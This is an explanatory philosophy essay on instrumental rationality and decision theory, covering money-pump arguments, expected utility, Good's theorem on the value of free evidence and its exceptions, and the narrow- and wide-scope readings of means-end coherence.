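# Instrumental rationality and decision theory: why there are constraints on how to achieve one's goals, whatever they are

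## Criticising choices without criticising goals

Instrumental rationality is the ability to choose effectively given one's goals and beliefs, whatever those goals are. Philosophers, economists and statisticians study it formally in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Decision theorists ask how a person's preferences, beliefs and choices must fit together for the person to do well by their own standards.

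Suppose someone wants A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. They own A. A dealer offers them C in exchange for A and a penny, and they accept because they want C more. For the same kind of reason, they then trade C and a penny for B, and B and a penny for A. They now own A again but have three pennies fewer. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay introducing such arguments, gives a version with pizza. A person who likes onion better than pineapple, pineapple better than mushroom, and mushroom better than onion pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, makes two more swaps for free, and ends up with mushroom again.

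We can find fault with the buyer's swaps without knowing which topping is best, or even supposing that one is, because the buyer could have kept the slice and the penny. There are six ways to rank three toppings from best to worst without ties, and a person with any of these rankings would have turned down at least one of the swaps. The question is whether we can criticise choices in general without taking a view of the goals behind them.

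### Hume on ends

The best-known argument for not judging goals comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be true or false. A passion, Hume's word for both desires and emotions, represents nothing. He writes that being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Only something that represents the world can contradict the truth, so a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

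Hume allows two loose senses in which a passion can be called unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person acting on it may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, strictly speaking, the judgment is mistaken, not the passion. If a man longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, the longing stops once he is convinced that it is not. Where there is no such mistake, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion. Hume's examples are meant to be hard to accept. He finds nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, in choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or in preferring what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater.

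Each of these examples is a single preference, and Hume's test applies to preferences one at a time. Wanting A more than B passes the test, as does wanting B more than C, and wanting C more than A. Hume does not ask in this section whether a person can sensibly hold all three together, and someone who accepts everything he says about single preferences can still find fault with the set.

Hume probably would not have agreed in those words. His remark about the lesser good suggests that he would not have called even the buyer in the circle unreasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), many philosophers read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, including the instrumental kind, since intentions and actions, like passions, are neither true nor false. Others dispute that reading. If his test is taken as an account of instrumental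 rationality, however, it clears some people who are irrational and faults some who are not. The same entry gives an example of each. In the first, which comes from the philosopher John Broome, a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is the only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, though he believes nothing false. In the second, a driver intends to get to Memphis, wrongly believes that he must stay on a certain highway to get there, and stays on it. His belief is false, but his intentions and beliefs are coherent.

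So a false belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of fault. Hume's protection of ultimate ends still stands, because we can say that the man on the windowsill is defeating his own purpose without judging whether life is worth wanting. Someone who follows Hume in reserving the word "reason" for discovering truth and falsehood may want another word for the man's fault, and may deny that he is obliged to correct it. But the fault still exists, and describing it takes a more precise vocabulary than Hume's.

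### A walker and an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard vocabulary with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker would rather not carry one if the day is dry but would much rather have one if it rains.

An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. Here there are three: dry with nothing to carry, dry but carrying the umbrella, and wet. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, cites a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description is incomplete if some further circumstance would make the agent like the outcome more or less. For a walker who minds the rain far more in suede shoes than in boots, "wet" covers at least two outcomes. A *state* is a way the world might be that affects the outcome and that the agent does not control. Here the two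 states are rain and no rain.

A person weakly *prefers* one option to another if they regard it as at least as desirable, and strictly prefers it if they regard it as more desirable. They are *indifferent* if they regard the two as equally desirable. The walker strictly prefers being dry and unburdened to being dry and burdened, and strictly prefers being dry and burdened to being wet, but may be indifferent between carrying a black umbrella and a blue one. Some economists identify preferences with patterns of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers take them to be judgments that explain choices. On that view, a person can choose badly by the standard of their own preferences.

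A *prospect* is a probability distribution over outcomes. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home gives the walker a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of being dry and unburdened. Taking it gives a prospect in which the walker is certain to be dry and burdened.

A *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies what to choose in every situation that may arise. Suppose the walker will hear a forecast of either rain or sun before setting out. The walker then has four strategies: take the umbrella in either case, in neither, only if the forecast is rain, or only if it is sun. The buyer in the opening case also has strategies, such as accepting every offer or refusing the first. Being able to assess a strategy as a whole matters because each of the three swaps looked like an improvement to the buyer, and the loss shows up only when one compares the whole series with not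 trading.

### Utility and expected utility

A *utility function* represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and this older meaning causes confusion. When most decision theorists today say that one outcome has more utility for a person than another, they mean only that the person prefers it. These preferences need not be selfish. If a parent would rather die than let their child die, their utility function assigns a higher number to the outcome in which the child lives. A utility function can just as easily represent the preferences of someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners.

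Utility is not the same as money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that it may make sense for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket and its prizes are the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the ducats are worth to each. Utility is also not an extra good that people should pursue in place of what they already want. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that a utility function would still describe the same behaviour if every number in it were doubled.

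With numbers for the outcomes and probabilities for how likely they are, one can give a number to a prospect as well. If a prospect has outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂, … uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its *expected utility* is

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The encyclopedia's figures for the walker are these:

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
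| Take the umbrella | dry, burdened: 5 | dry, burdened: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, unburdened: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. According to expected utility theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella.

The spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose the probabilities stay the same, but the utilities are now 2 for wet, 4 for dry and burdened, and 8 for dry and unburdened. The three outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The spacing represents how good a chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, the walker would need before giving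 up the certainty of being dry and burdened. On the first set of numbers, 5 is halfway between 0 and 10, so the walker would need at least an even chance. On the second, 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8, so a one-in-three chance would be enough. The actual chance of a dry day is 0.4, which is enough for a walker with the second set of utilities but not for one with the first, who minds a soaking more relative to the bother of an umbrella.

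The zero point and the unit, by contrast, are arbitrary. Doubling every number in the table and adding one changes the expected utilities to 11 and 9 but keeps their order. We therefore cannot tell from two people's utility functions which of them is better off, or which would gain more from a dry afternoon.

None of this shows that the walker ought to go by the weighted sum rather than another rule, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. The arguments for the weighted sum start from axioms about preference, and people dispute several of those axioms. So far the weighted sum is just a way of ranking options, and we have not identified a mistake made by someone who ranks them differently.

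### Bad goals, bad luck and bad choosing

One can identify some mistakes without the formula. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is at least as good in every respect or state that counts, and better in some. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay critical of some uses of the idea, compares strategies by respects, so that a strategy is dominated if it is worse than an alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The buyer who goes round the circle follows a dominated strategy, ending with A and three pennies fewer when the buyer could have had A and the pennies. One can also compare strategies by states. Suppose the walker owns two umbrellas of equal weight, one sound and one badly torn. If it stays dry, the choice between them makes no difference. If it rains, the torn one leaves the walker both wet and burdened. Taking the torn umbrella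 is therefore dominated, and one can say so without knowing how likely rain is. In the textbook chapter *Making Good Choices*, a diner's choice of a dominated restaurant is likewise irrational given her own goal, and she needs no probabilities to see this.

Authors differ over how much better the alternative has to be. *Eliminating Dominated Strategies*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, deals with games and defines one strategy as dominating another only if it does better against every action of the other players. By that kind of standard, the torn umbrella would not count as dominated, since it does equally well on a dry day. The weaker requirement is more useful here, because a person who gives something up in one state and gains nothing in any other has already done worse than they needed to. Comparing options state by state assumes that the choice doesn't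 affect which state comes about, which is a safe enough assumption for umbrellas and the weather.

Often neither of two options dominates the other. Taking a sound umbrella is better if it rains, and leaving it at home is better if the day stays dry. A walker who leaves it when the formula favours taking it has at worst taken a poor gamble. If the day stays dry, as it will four times in ten, that walker gets the best outcome of all, while one who took the umbrella has carried it needlessly. These results do not show who chose better. A decision should be judged by the information the person had when making it, and a good decision can turn out badly.

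False information can have the same effect as bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol, believing it is gin. The result is awful, but the person's action still fits their aim and belief. If they ignored a label or a smell, the criticism should be about how they formed the belief.

Criticising a goal is different from criticising how someone pursues it. The same entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will do it, and intends to press it. He chooses his means well, but what he wants is wrong. On theories that tie reasons to what is of value, he ought not to press the button, however well it serves his aim. Expected utility theory doesn't support this criticism. As Thoma observes, it rules out certain combinations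 of preferences but no particular ends, so anyone who thinks that some ends are irrational in themselves will find it an incomplete theory of practical rationality at best.

Neither bad luck nor a bad goal can explain why the buyer with circular preferences loses money. No chance event was involved, and whether A, B and C are toppings, hospitals or weapons, the buyer has paid three times for something they already had. But if the buyer did not know that the second and third offers were coming, or could not think far enough ahead to take them into account, the loss may reflect ignorance or limited reasoning and need not show a defect in the preferences, as *there are no coherence theorems* rightly points out. The criticism also depends on a full description of the outcomes, because a buyer who enjoys the haggling has got something for the three pennies.

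If the buyer knew what was coming, could reason about it, and cared only about what they would own at the end, the remaining fault is in how they chose. Their way of choosing was bad by their own standard because it wasted three pennies. Decision theorists who rely on cases like this one hold that people can be criticised in this way whatever their goals.

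## Epistemic and instrumental rationality

If the drinker who thought petrol was gin ignored the smell, the mistake was in how the drinker formed that belief. Philosophers call this a failure of *epistemic rationality*, which means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and tend to be accurate. Epistemic rationality applies to beliefs and degrees of confidence, such as the walker's 0.6 confidence in rain, while instrumental rationality applies to choices and the intentions behind them.

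*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes a similar contrast between theoretical and practical reason. Normally, a reason to believe something is evidence that makes it more likely to be true, while a reason to do something is a consideration that makes it worth doing. Theoretical reasoning changes what a person believes, and practical reasoning changes what they intend. On some views, practical reason also includes working out which ends are worth having, so it may cover more than instrumental rationality.

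Fit with the evidence and accuracy can come apart. A jury may convict an innocent man on excellent evidence. Accuracy matters in its own right in some arguments for the laws of probability, but for sorting cases it is easier to ask whether a belief is well-founded, meaning that it fits the evidence the person has, even if it turns out false. Well-founded and ill-founded beliefs can each go with effective or ineffective choice. Take a walker who minds a soaking enough that a 0.6 chance of rain makes the umbrella worth carrying:

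| | Effective choice | Ineffective choice |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded belief | Reads a good forecast, puts rain at 0.6, takes the umbrella | Reads a good forecast, puts rain at 0.6, leaves the umbrella |
| Ill-founded belief | Expects sun because of a horoscope, leaves the umbrella | Expects a downpour because of a horoscope, leaves the umbrella |

On a dry day, even the walker who made both mistakes does better than the one who made neither.

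### Beliefs that pay

A better-founded belief helps the walkers get what they want, but in other cases a person would do better by their own goals with a worse-founded one.

The best-known such case is Pascal's wager, from the *Pensées* (1670) of the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. He held that reason cannot settle whether God exists and recommended believing anyway. In modern terms, a believer gains an infinite good if God exists and loses at most some finite pleasures if not. Any probability above zero, however small, multiplied by an infinite good is infinite, so believing has the higher expected utility. One well-known objection, from Denis Diderot, is that an imam could reason in the same way. Another is that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe also has infinite expected utility, since half of infinity is still infinite. Even a flawless version of the argument would show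 only that believing has high expected utility, without making God's existence any more probable. Pascal did not expect the argument to produce belief directly, and he advised unbelievers who accepted it to act like believers, taking holy water and ordering masses, until belief came.

The same thing happens with smaller prizes. Suppose a millionaire will pay anyone who sincerely believes that the Earth is flat. Few people could manage this by trying, but a good hypnotist might help, and a person who needs the money might be sensible to visit one. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly examines schemes like this for controlling what one believes, and asks whether the expected consequences of holding a belief can affect how rational it is to hold it. The visit to the hypnotist is an effective means to the prize, but the belief it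 produces still goes against the evidence. If the prize were instead for believing that the kitchen window is open, the person could open it, and the belief would then be well-founded.

A sick person's confidence in recovering is a harder case, because the belief itself affects the chance of recovery. Suppose that 30 per cent of doubtful patients recover, and 50 per cent of confident ones. A doubtful patient has a good reason to become confident. But if becoming confident means being 90 per cent sure of recovery, the patient will be too sure, since only half of confident patients recover. A patient who knows these figures and is exactly as sure as the evidence warrants may not be confident enough to benefit. If instead 90 per cent of confident patients recovered, the confidence would be well-founded once the patient had it.

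Beliefs can also be well-founded and useless. If someone spends an afternoon counting the words in an old telephone directory, and checks the count, their belief about the total fits the evidence about as well as any belief can. But they have wasted the afternoon unless they wanted the number for something or enjoy counting.

### Are epistemic norms instrumental?

Some philosophers think that the two kinds of rationality are more closely related than these cases suggest. According to *epistemic instrumentalism*, epistemic norms such as "believe what your evidence supports" hold because accurate beliefs serve our goals. W. V. Quine compared the part of epistemology that gives advice to engineering and called this part the technology of truth-seeking. The view is attractive because it doesn't require evidence to have a special kind of authority. We already understand why someone who wants a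 bridge to stay up should follow an engineer's advice, and on this view we should follow evidence for the same sort of reason. An instrumentalist can restrict the relevant goals to believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, so that the millionaire's prize doesn't count in favour of believing that the Earth is flat.

Kelly objects, in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), that a person may not have any such goal about a given subject. Suppose a man doesn't care on which day of the week his neighbour's grandfather was born, and the neighbour reads him the birth notice, which gives the day as Tuesday. He now has an excellent reason to believe it was Tuesday, and it would be unreasonable for him to believe it was Friday, although neither belief will affect anything he wants. If the reason came from his goals, he should have no reason here. Cases where the person wants not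 to know are worse for the instrumentalist. Someone who overhears who the villain is in a novel they were looking forward to reading has a strong reason to believe what they heard, even though believing it defeats one of their goals.

Instrumentalists can reply that we all have a general interest in truth, because we can't foresee which truths we will need. Many facts that seem useless are ones we might need. But someone can be as sure as he is of anything that he will never need a particular fact, and still have just as strong a reason to believe it.

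A better reply appeals to rules. People who habitually follow their evidence probably do better, whatever they want, than people who stop each time to ask whether a truth is worth having. The belief about Tuesday is then rational because forming it follows a useful rule, even if the belief itself is useless. As with other appeals to rules, it is unclear why someone should follow a useful rule when they can see that breaking it would do them good, as in the case of the overheard villain. The instrumentalist can answer that people mostly can't stop responding to evidence at will, so they can't really make such exceptions. But this answer depends on human psychology, and it wouldn't apply to someone who could reliably change their beliefs through hypnosis.

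Other instrumentalists appeal to the aims of the groups we belong to. My neighbours rely on what I tell them, so they have an interest in my beliefs being accurate even when I do not. This covers more cases than an appeal to my own goals, but some truths are of no use to anyone, and a person who does not share the group's aims may ask why those aims should bind them.

Instrumentalists might hold that what a person epistemically ought to believe varies with what they want. Kelly's cases count heavily against that view. Or they might hold that the epistemic norm is simply to follow one's evidence, and that our goals explain why anyone should care about it. On this second view, the man who believes in Friday has broken the norm, and instrumentalists can call him epistemically irrational. They deny only that he has a further reason to care. I am less sure that Kelly's cases refute this view,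 because our sense that the man is making a mistake does not settle what sort of authority the norm has.

Every version of the view depends on the claim that accurate beliefs are useful to people with very different goals. A theorem in decision theory proves a limited version of this claim.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. A horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given that and much else. Ayer was criticising a theory that treats probability as a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that theory each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, yet anyone would rather bet on the figure that takes in more. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had asked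 much the same question in 1931. If all we know about a face-down card is that it was drawn from a full pack, it has a 3/13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). If we then notice a mark on its back, and know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1/5. Hosiasson wanted to know why we are more satisfied with the second number.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that someone who maximises expected utility never lowers their expected utility by looking at free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey had already proved such a result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, as had L. J. Savage in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

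A grower must plant one of two crops before a summer that is equally likely to be wet or dry. Crop A has a utility of 10 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one. Crop B has a utility of 4 in either. Without further evidence about the weather, A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is higher than B's 4, so the grower plants A.

Now suppose the grower can first consult a free forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time in both wet and dry summers. Half the time the forecast is "wet", which makes the probability of a wet summer 0.8. A is then worth 8, so the grower plants A. The other half of the time the forecast is "dry", which makes the probability of a wet summer 0.2. A is then worth only 2, so the grower plants B, which is worth 4. Before seeing the forecast, the grower can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. A perfect forecast would raise this to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

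The grower might still regret having looked at the forecast. One time in ten, the forecast is "dry" but the summer is wet, so the grower plants B and gets 4 instead of the 10 that A would have brought. Four times in ten, the forecast is "dry" and the summer is dry, so the grower gets 4 from B instead of 0 from A. The average gain is 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 1. The theorem is about this average, as judged before seeing the forecast.

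Some evidence is worth nothing because it would not change the decision. If the forecast were right only 55 per cent of the time, A would be worth 5.5 after "wet" and 4.5 after "dry". The grower would plant A in either case and could expect 5, the same as without a forecast. Here a forecast is useful only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

In the proof, EU(a) is the expected utility of an act a as things stand, P(e) is the probability that the evidence will be e, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a given e.

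1. The present value of an act is the average of its values after each possible piece of evidence: EU(a) = Σ P(e) EU(a | e).
2. After learning e, the agent takes whichever act is then best. Its value, max EU(b | e) over all available acts b, is at least EU(a | e).
3. So the value of looking first, Σ P(e) max EU(b | e), is at least Σ P(e) EU(a | e), which is EU(a).

Since this holds for every act a, it holds for the one that is best without the evidence. Looking first is strictly better unless some single act is at least as good as every other whichever piece of evidence turns up. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow's *Don’t Look Now* compares this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximise total net income will do at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for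 each American state separately as by choosing any one regime for the whole country.

We can also think of the forecast as adding strategies. With it, the grower can plant A whatever the forecast (worth 5), plant B whatever the forecast (4), follow the forecast (6), or do the opposite (3). The first two are worth what A and B were worth without the forecast, so the best of the four is worth at least as much as the better of A and B.

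The proof holds whatever the utilities stand for. A saboteur who wants the grower to do badly, and who can secretly choose the crop, has utilities of −10, 0 and −4 in place of the grower's 10, 0 and 4. Without evidence, the saboteur's best choice is B, with a utility of −4. With the 80 per cent forecast, they choose B after "wet" and A after "dry", for an expected utility of 0.5 × −4 + 0.5 × −2 = −3. The forecast is therefore worth 1 to the saboteur, as it is to the grower.

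This gives instrumentalists some of what they need, since evidence is useful in the same way to people with opposed goals. It does not help with the belief about Tuesday, because by the theorem evidence that bears on no choice has a value of exactly zero, and a person loses nothing by ignoring it. The theorem is also about whether to gather evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about evidence that we already possess. According to Torsell, Good answered that we can treat what we already know as a record, and consulting the record as one more observation. If consulting it takes almost no time or effort, it is worth doing.

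### Where looking first can hurt

Information is "free" only if getting it uses up nothing of value, including time and other opportunities. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, notes that nobody should read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light. If consulting a forecast takes away a fixed amount of utility, the grower should give up at most 1 for the 80 per cent forecast and at most 2 for the perfect one.

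The proof also assumes that gathering evidence changes nothing but the agent's beliefs. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and tells Abbott he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. In an example of Schwarz's, someone who would like to read a crime novel for the suspense can first read a free summary that names the villain, but doing so would spoil the book. Reading the novel with the ending known seems to be a different act from reading it in suspense, or to have a different outcome. If so, the summary changes the reader's options as well as their beliefs, which violates the assumption.

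The most important exception in practice arises when other people react to what someone knows. George Akerlof's 1970 study of the used-car market made such cases famous in economics. Suppose a car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to the owner and $2,000 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth $4,000 on average to the owner and $6,000 to the buyer, and they might settle on a price of $5,000.

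Now suppose the owner inspects the car while the buyer watches, but the buyer cannot learn the result. At a price of 5 the owner would sell only a faulty car, so the buyer will not pay 5. The owner would want at least 8 for a sound car, but would also sell a faulty one at that price, so the buyer would be paying 8 for a car worth 6 on average. The owner therefore keeps a sound car, worth 8, and sells a faulty one for perhaps 1. Before the inspection, the owner's expected payoff is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 from selling without inspecting. If the owner had inspected the car in secret, the buyer would still have paid 5, and the owner's expected payoff would have been 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. The inspection therefore hurts the owner only because the buyer knows about it.

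Schwarz gives a stranger case, in which someone has reacted in advance. A psychologist knows which of two boxes you tend to pick when you have nothing to go on, and she has put a dollar in that one. If you simply pick, you can expect to get the dollar. A friend offers you a note naming the box with the dollar in it, and you are 90 per cent sure that the note is right. If you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. This assumes causal decision theory, on which we value an act by what it would bring about. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails on evidential decision theory, on which we value an act by what it is evidence for. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand. She offers to let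 you look inside the closed box before you choose. An evidential theorist will refuse, because they know that after looking they would take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the closed one is empty.

A further condition is that the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap. The grower hears either "wet" or "dry", and knows which. Ahmed and Salow describe a case where the evidence does overlap. A clock has one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions, all equally likely beforehand. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one place either way. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, each bet is worth 50 cents to you, so you buy neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose.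 The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so you are certain to lose 60 cents if you look, even though looking is free.

If you knew that your evidence was exactly "52 to 54", you could infer that the hand was at 53. The example therefore requires that you can have this evidence without knowing that it is exactly what you have, and many people would deny that this is possible. Ahmed and Salow reply that the question is not obvious either way, which is enough to show that the advice to look first is not a platitude. The example also depends on how you spread your confidence, because you would not buy the losing bet if you put more than 40 per cent on the middle position. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues more generally that free evidence can be worth refusing if evidence can include facts about the external world and rationality requires the standard way of updating on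 it. In response to failures of this sort, Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, defends a replacement principle for resolute agents, who choose a plan at the start and keep to it.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to observations that make something more probable but not certain. The result does not hold in every theory of choice, however. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that it can fail for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to represent with a single probability, and some theories that allow for risk aversion also permit people to decline free evidence.

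Several writers count such failures against those theories because they think it absurd to refuse free evidence. Neth replies that expected utility maximisers can have good reason to refuse it too. Good assumed that you will update by *conditionalisation*, which means adopting as your new probabilities the ones you previously held conditional on what you have learned, and that you are certain you will do this. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and who should obviously decline to see the result. More ordinary doubts are also enough, such as a gambler's suspicion that a charming stranger at the racetrack will talk them into a bad bet. If the grower thinks there is a chance q of getting confused and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests, consulting it is worth 6 − 3q, which is less than 5 once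 q is more than a third.

Neth adds that you should not be certain of updating properly, even if in fact you always will, because whether you will is an empirical matter and a stroke, for example, could prevent it. So not everyone who maximises expected utility is required to be willing to look at free evidence. Someone who wants to criticise rival theories for giving people reasons to refuse free evidence can still restrict the comparison to people who are sure that they will update properly and to evidence that meets Good's other conditions. Under those restrictions, expected utility maximisers never have a reason to refuse, but followers of some rival theories still do.

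## Taking the means to one's ends

Good's theorem holds for people who have exact probabilities and maximise expected utility. A simpler constraint, *means-end coherence*, applies to anyone who intends to do anything. It requires people to intend whatever they believe is necessary to achieve an end they intend. Suppose a woman has resolved to stop smoking this week. She believes that she will stop only if she decides now to give up buying cigarettes, but she hasn't decided this and still buys a packet every morning. We can tell that she is irrational without knowing whether she has any good reason to stop. The man who sings on the windowsill of the burning hotel is irrational in the same way.

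The classic statement of the requirement to take the means to one's ends is in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant writes that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it that are in their power, so far as reason determines what they do. He calls an instruction to take such means a hypothetical imperative, because it applies only to someone who has the end. He thought moral requirements were categorical imperatives, which apply whatever one's ends are.

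Willing an end is more than wanting it. Raz points out in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005) that people want many things without making them their ends, because they are too lazy to pursue them, see no chance of success, or want something else more. A smoker who only wishes she could stop is not incoherent when she buys cigarettes.

Even someone who intends an end need not intend every step towards it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she will cause it whether she intends it or not. Similarly, a new doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, since she can expect to form that intention when the time comes. To allow for such cases, we can say that a person is means-end incoherent at a given time if,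 at that time, they

- intend to do E,
- believe that they will do E only if they now intend to do M, and
- do not intend to do M.

By this definition, a smoker who thinks she can safely wait until Friday to decide whether to buy is still coherent. Cases that meet all three conditions may be rare.

### Wicked ends

The obvious way to state the requirement is that if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary to it, you ought to intend the means. Philosophers call this the *narrow-scope* reading because the "ought" applies only to intending the means.

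Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, he ought to intend to kill his rival. But he plainly ought not to, and his decision to stay in power cannot have changed that. This is the *bootstrapping* objection: if the narrow-scope reading were right, people could give themselves reasons to do anything by adopting an end that required it.

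Some philosophers have held that all our reasons depend on our ends. Kiesewetter and Worsnip reconstruct an argument for this view in *Structural Rationality*. The argument is that it is irrational not to intend what we believe to be the means to our ends, so anyone who doesn't intend them must be ignoring a reason, and that reason can only have come from the end. In 1983, Stephen Darwall rejected the step from being irrational to ignoring a reason. If someone intends to kill a man as violently as possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one, we can say that their attitudes do not fit together without supposing that they had any reason to use a cleaver.

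The same problem arises for beliefs. If believing something gave us a reason to believe whatever follows from it, then believing anything would give us a reason to believe it, since every statement follows from itself.

John Broome's solution is to let the "ought" cover the whole conditional:

- *Narrow scope:* if you intend the end and believe the means necessary, you ought (to intend the means).
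- *Wide scope:* you ought (to intend the means, if you intend the end and believe the means necessary).

On the wide-scope reading, you ought not to have the end and the belief but lack the intention. The ruler can comply by giving up his ambition, so it does not follow that he ought to intend the killing. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, compares this inference to a familiar fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. But if Tom is a bachelor, it does not follow that he is necessarily unmarried, because he could have married last year.

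Raz objects that the ruler still has a reason to kill his rival. If he has a reason either to give up his ambition or to kill his rival, then killing the rival is one way of doing what he has reason to do, so he has a reason to do it. Broome replies with a case in which you have reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but you have no reason to kill yourself. Even if you had only a very slight reason to stay alive, the fact that dying would prevent hunger would not count against it at all.

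Someone might insist that you have a reason to kill yourself, but that it is so much weaker than the reasons against it that nobody would mention it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* observes that a defender of the wide-scope reading could then say the same of the ruler's reason to kill his rival, and the objection would no longer be convincing.

The case is harder if the ruler cannot give up either his ambition or his belief. He can then become coherent only by intending to kill his rival. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take any necessary means to what they ought to do, he ought to intend the killing after all. Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. A person who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that matter, so this reason does not apply to him. But if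 the ruler does not know that his ambition is fixed, he might deliberate carefully before deciding to kill, and that deliberation looks like self-government.

The wide-scope reading is easier to defend if we deny that people ought to take every necessary means to what they ought to do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. He cannot review it without accepting the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. It seems he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter answers that he ought to accept and write the review, since otherwise he could not do everything he ought to do. If Kiesewetter is right, a defender of the wide-scope reading needs another reply.

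### Three ways to become coherent

The smoker could become coherent by deciding to stop buying cigarettes, by giving up her resolution, or by ceasing to believe that she has to stop buying them. Critics of the wide-scope reading raise the *symmetry objection*, that it is wrong to permit all three equally. If she persuades herself, without new evidence, that she can buy a packet a day and still stop smoking, she seems less rational than if she had done either of the other two. Critics add that giving up the resolution looks more like escaping the requirement than meeting it, just as a person who sells their car escapes the duty to insure it.

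A defender can reply that means-end coherence only restricts which attitudes a person may combine, while other norms govern how someone should get out of a bad combination. The smoker who persuades herself has corrected one fault by committing another, because she now believes something against her evidence. That is a failure of epistemic rationality, so the means-end requirement doesn't need to prohibit it.

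It is less clear that giving up the end is second-rate. As Raz notes, reluctance to take the means can be evidence that there is good reason to abandon the end. A ruler who gives up his ambition because he cannot bring himself to plan a murder has corrected the fault in the better way. The narrow-scope reading handles this case badly, because it requires him to plan the murder for as long as he keeps the ambition. The symmetry objection therefore seems to show only that the wide-scope requirement is not a complete guide to changing one's mind.

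### Why be coherent?

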